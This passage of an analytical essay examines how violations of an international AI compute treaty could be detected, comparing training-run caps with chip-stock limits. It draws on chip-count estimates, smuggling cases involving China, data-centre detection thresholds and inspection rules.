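Even the most basic classification, which separates training, inference and non-AI computing, still needs testing. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests starting with measurements that make this distinction. Public computing centres could help test the techniques on work whose nature was already known. Before the comprehensive test ban, an international group of seismologists similarly spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that the treaty later adopted. Daley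 recommends joint tests for AI as well, but in much shorter cycles.

Protecting secrets may be harder than measuring a training run. Code, training data and model parameters are among an AI company's most valuable possessions. Cryptographers are working on proofs that would confirm a run's size without revealing its contents. Daley cites recent research that reduced leaks of sensitive information in six narrow tasks, but he calls it "conjecture" that this could work for the largest systems against a hostile state. He also fears a vicious circle in which a government worried about spying allows less access, making the other side more doubtful and leading it to demand more. Better AI could make this worse, because an adversary might use it years later to extract secrets from records that seemed harmless at the time.

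### The five conditions

| Condition | From outside | With declarations and inspected records |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Good for the largest data centres, poor for a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP | Good at known sites |
| Identification | Poor, since training resembles other work and estimates of its size are rough | Potentially good, once the methods have passed serious tests |
| Attribution | Usually good, but weaker if chips are rented or the run is split between sites | Good if every declared run names who is responsible |
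| Application of the rule | Poor near the cap, even with agreed definitions | Good for undeclared runs far above the reporting line, still disputable near the cap |
| Public proof | Poor, since photographs show a building and not a run | Uncertain, because the best evidence contains secrets |

Without declarations, a government that broke the cap could usually credibly deny it. It could admit to having a huge data centre but say the chips had trained several smaller models, much as Moscow admitted its nuclear tests but disputed their yields. The clearest exception would be a data centre so large and busy that no plausible mix of permitted work could explain it, but AI companies already run very large data centres for their customers.

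Declarations and inspections could make a large breach much harder for the governments involved to deny to each other, but they would do less to convince everyone else. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block a finding against itself. The accuser could then publish its conclusion, but probably not the code and snapshots behind it. After a nuclear test, by contrast, foreign seismologists can download the recordings and repeat the analysis.

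## Would exceeding a limit on chip stocks be clear?

A chip outlasts the training run it was used for, so inspectors who miss it at first may find it later. To judge compliance with a limit on chip stocks, they would have to add up new production, declared stocks and any undeclared stocks.

New production is the easiest to count because so few companies can make advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could compare these companies' records. If a factory understated its output, the records would show more memory than the reported chips required.

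China also makes AI chips, designed by Huawei, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because such plants are too large and complex.

Declared stock takes more work to check, but inspectors can visit the racks and count the chips. The hardest part is the undeclared stock that already exists when an agreement starts. Those chips left the factories before anyone was monitoring shipments, so they would make a running total wrong for as long as the agreement lasts, as hidden missiles do under a missile treaty.

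### How many chips exist

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates chip sales and ownership from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and assigned another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. The data centres that Epoch has identified house only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

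Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but they are evidently H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total was about 20 million. The number of physical chips is different, because one of Google's newest processors counts as 2.3 H100s and some older chips count as much less than one.

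An error of 5 per cent in a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000, each able to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Epoch AI has already made a mistake of this size, even though nobody had hidden anything from it. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it removed about a million H100-equivalents from its total after finding that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice.

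Inspectors with access to sales records would count chips more accurately than outsiders, but they would still need to agree on when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts most chips from the moment their maker records the revenue. The buyer at that point may be a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre. Two governments that start counting at different points could therefore honestly report different totals for the same stock on the same day.

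If production kept growing, the original error would matter less each year, because new chips that inspectors had tracked from the factory would soon outnumber the old ones. A limit would stop that growth, so the error would remain a large share of the total until the old chips wore out or became obsolete. Governments could reduce the error by recording production before agreeing on a limit.

### Finding a data centre

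If records don't account for every chip, monitors have to look for the buildings that house the missing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The most visible sign of a large computing site is its cooling equipment. Ten megawatts of computing fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

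Electricity records become less useful in the same way. One 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. It put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a program, written by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer, that tries to recognise data centres from public information. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test cannot show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find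 smaller sites. They also could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and deliberate concealment would make detection harder at any size.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. It notes that even fairly small sites may matter if a training run is split between them.

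### How many restricted chips does China have?

American export controls have already led to a long argument about China's stock of chips. China has not declared what it holds, so estimating the stock is harder than it would be for inspectors under an agreement. The case shows how much outsiders can establish without declarations.

The best-known accusation concerns DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said the company was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after Nvidia's H100. *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips* reports that Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation and called the alleged scheme "farfetched".

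A senior American official made a similar accusation in February. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports the official's view that the Blackwell chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond, so outsiders had an anonymous accusation but no published evidence or denial to check.

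Better public evidence appeared on 12 November, when Unemployment Labs published Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue examined models that Chinese companies had released for anyone to download. Training starts from random numbers, and how a computer generates them depends partly on how many processor cores its chip has. Traces of those numbers remain in the finished model. DePue recovered the traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings for any that reproduced them.

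Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the H100's generation. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The only other explanation DePue identified was specially configured AMD hardware, which is also restricted. He ruled it out for one DeepSeek model and thought it very unlikely for the others.

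This comes close to public proof that somebody started these models on Blackwells, since other researchers can download the same files and repeat the search. It does not strictly prove that Blackwells did the rest of the training. DePue also says it does not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. A Chinese company could have rented them in another country.

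The fingerprints are also weak evidence of the total. DePue estimated that five of the models each needed between 500 and 3,000 Blackwells. Even if every run used separate chips, the five together would have needed fewer than 10,000, or a little over 20,000 H100-equivalents.

Estimates of all the chips smuggled into China are much larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch began with cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases. One is an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of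 them at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. The total is about 350,000 if the known cases are 80 per cent of it, and 2.8 million if they are 10 per cent. Both figures assume that every allegation is true. Epoch made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, and combined it with the first.

Other estimates look similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed some of the same assumptions about dealers, so the three estimates are not independent.

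Suppose a treaty had limited China to 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's range for smuggling to the 1.12 million that China is thought to have acquired legally gives these results:

| Smuggled stock | China's total | Position under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low estimate) | 1.4 million | 6% below |
| 660,000 (central estimate) | 1.8 million | 19% above |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2.7 million | 81% above |

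An accuser could believe in good faith that China was far over the limit, and China could cite the same study to argue that it might be complying.

Trade records add to the suspicion of smuggling but don't establish how many chips have reached China. According to Epoch, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) argued on 4 December that such gaps make smuggling "undeniable" and that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. It concedes that countries' trade figures never match exactly and that these figures include ordinary servers, but argues that the prices point to AI chips.

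Their figure is hard to compare with Epoch's because it is in units of power. It could mean about 1 million H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and the figure includes cooling and other equipment, or more than 3 million if the chips are Blackwells and the figure covers only the chips.

### Whose chips are they?

The law has been as unclear as the numbers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that American officials worried in June that a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. If it had, some purchases that looked like violations may have been legal.

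A new American rule took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said it was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely in other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. BIS also makes claims in the rule about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, and the firm considers these claims contestable.

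The dispute has reached Congress. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of how officials handled the Megaspeed investigation. As of early December, the total number of restricted chips in China was still unknown.

A treaty would have to specify in advance whose limit remotely used chips count against, because inspectors could know everything about the chips and still disagree about this. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips going into Malaysian data centres for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. These could count against Malaysia because they are located there, against China because a Chinese company uses them, or against the owner's country. Epoch attributes rented chips to the cloud company, while the American rule is based on where the customer has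 its headquarters.

### Rules that would make a breach plainer

Governments could avoid some arguments about the total by registering every chip. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of where chips are. Each chip would be registered at the factory, and its owner would report every move until the chip was destroyed in front of inspectors. A chip missing from the register would be a breach in itself, as an unlisted missile was under New START. Finding one undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s would be enough to show a violation, even though that is only 0.05 per cent of the world's stock and smaller than the error in any overall count.

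Inspectors could check a random sample of chips at a declared site. If 5 per cent of the chips were unregistered, a sample of 100 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with visits, counts and security cameras, which need no new technology. Later, signals exchanged between chips and servers around the world could confirm the chips' locations, but engineers would first have to make the chips much harder to tamper with. Neither method would find chips at an undeclared site.

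The treaty could make it a breach to refuse an inspection of a suspected undeclared site. The accuser would then need to know only that the host had kept inspectors out, not what was inside the building. It was clear to everyone that Russia had refused inspections under New START, even though the number of Russian warheads was not clear. For such a rule to work, the treaty would need to specify how many visits each side could demand, how quickly the host had to let inspectors in and what it could cover during a visit. Without those details, a government could delay for weeks and deny that it had refused.

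A refusal to admit inspectors would also not prove that a government had undeclared chips. Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and a government might close a building because codebreakers worked there. The rule makes the breach clear, but other governments would still have to decide whether it mattered.

The treaty could remove another source of argument by giving each chip model a fixed value, much as START I counted every SS-18 missile as ten warheads. The choice of values would matter a great deal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. A limit on the number of chips would count an H20 the same as an H100, while a limit on H100-equivalents would count it as about 15% of one, even though its memory bandwidth arguably makes it better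 than the H100 at running finished models.

The new American rule uses a similar measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the rule's threshold of 12 million equals about 750 H100s. The rule adds up the performance of "linked data centers" that share their work, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting its chips between buildings.

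### What these rules would cost

A complete register of chips would expose military secrets, as monitoring training runs would. Governments could instead give inspectors only regional totals, or use location checks that reveal only a chip's general area, but inspectors would then find it harder to confirm that no chips were missing.

A limit on chip stocks would mostly burden civilian companies. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors could therefore examine most of the stock by dealing with five owners. But Google and Meta also use their chips for search, advertising and recommendations, and a limit low enough to slow AI development would restrict those uses too. If governments exempted those uses, inspectors would have to judge what each chip was used for,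 which its owner can change in minutes.

The rules would also become outdated quickly. A limit of one million physical chips would allow a country to more than double its computing power by replacing H100s with Blackwells. Counting each chip model as a fixed amount of computing power would prevent that, but negotiators would have to agree on the amount for every new chip, and each government would want low figures for its own chips. Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate and work best for training. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, though developers may learn to use them for work that now needs AI chips.

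### Stock limits and training-run caps compared

The table assumes that governments declare their chips and training runs and admit inspectors.

| Condition | Training-run cap | Chip-stock limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Good at known sites, but a secret run may end before anyone looks | Good for new production and large sites, poor for small undeclared clusters |
| Identification | Depends on records and on methods that still need testing | Good, since an inspector can read a chip's model and serial number |
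| Attribution | Good for declared runs, weaker if several countries host parts of one | Good for whoever holds the chips, disputable if the user is abroad |
| Application of the rule | Disputable near the cap, clear for large undeclared runs | Disputable near the ceiling, clear for unregistered chips |
| Public proof | Uncertain, because the best evidence contains code and data | Better, because photographs and serial numbers reveal little about the models |

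Violations of a stock limit are easier to identify and to prove publicly. Inspectors who find an undeclared hall of chips can photograph it and publish the serial numbers without exposing a company's code, and the manufacturer can confirm what it sold. The evidence also lasts longer, although chips are easier to move than missile silos.

A small excess would not be clear under either a limit on chip stocks or a cap on training runs. Unless inspectors happened to find unregistered chips, a government 5 per cent over its chip limit could deny it about as safely as a company whose training run was 5 per cent over the cap. Chips that nobody declared at the start are the largest gap in a stock limit. They also weaken a cap on training runs, because inspectors cannot check what unknown machines have computed. A cap therefore needs much of the same chip register as a stock limit, which can work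 without a cap.
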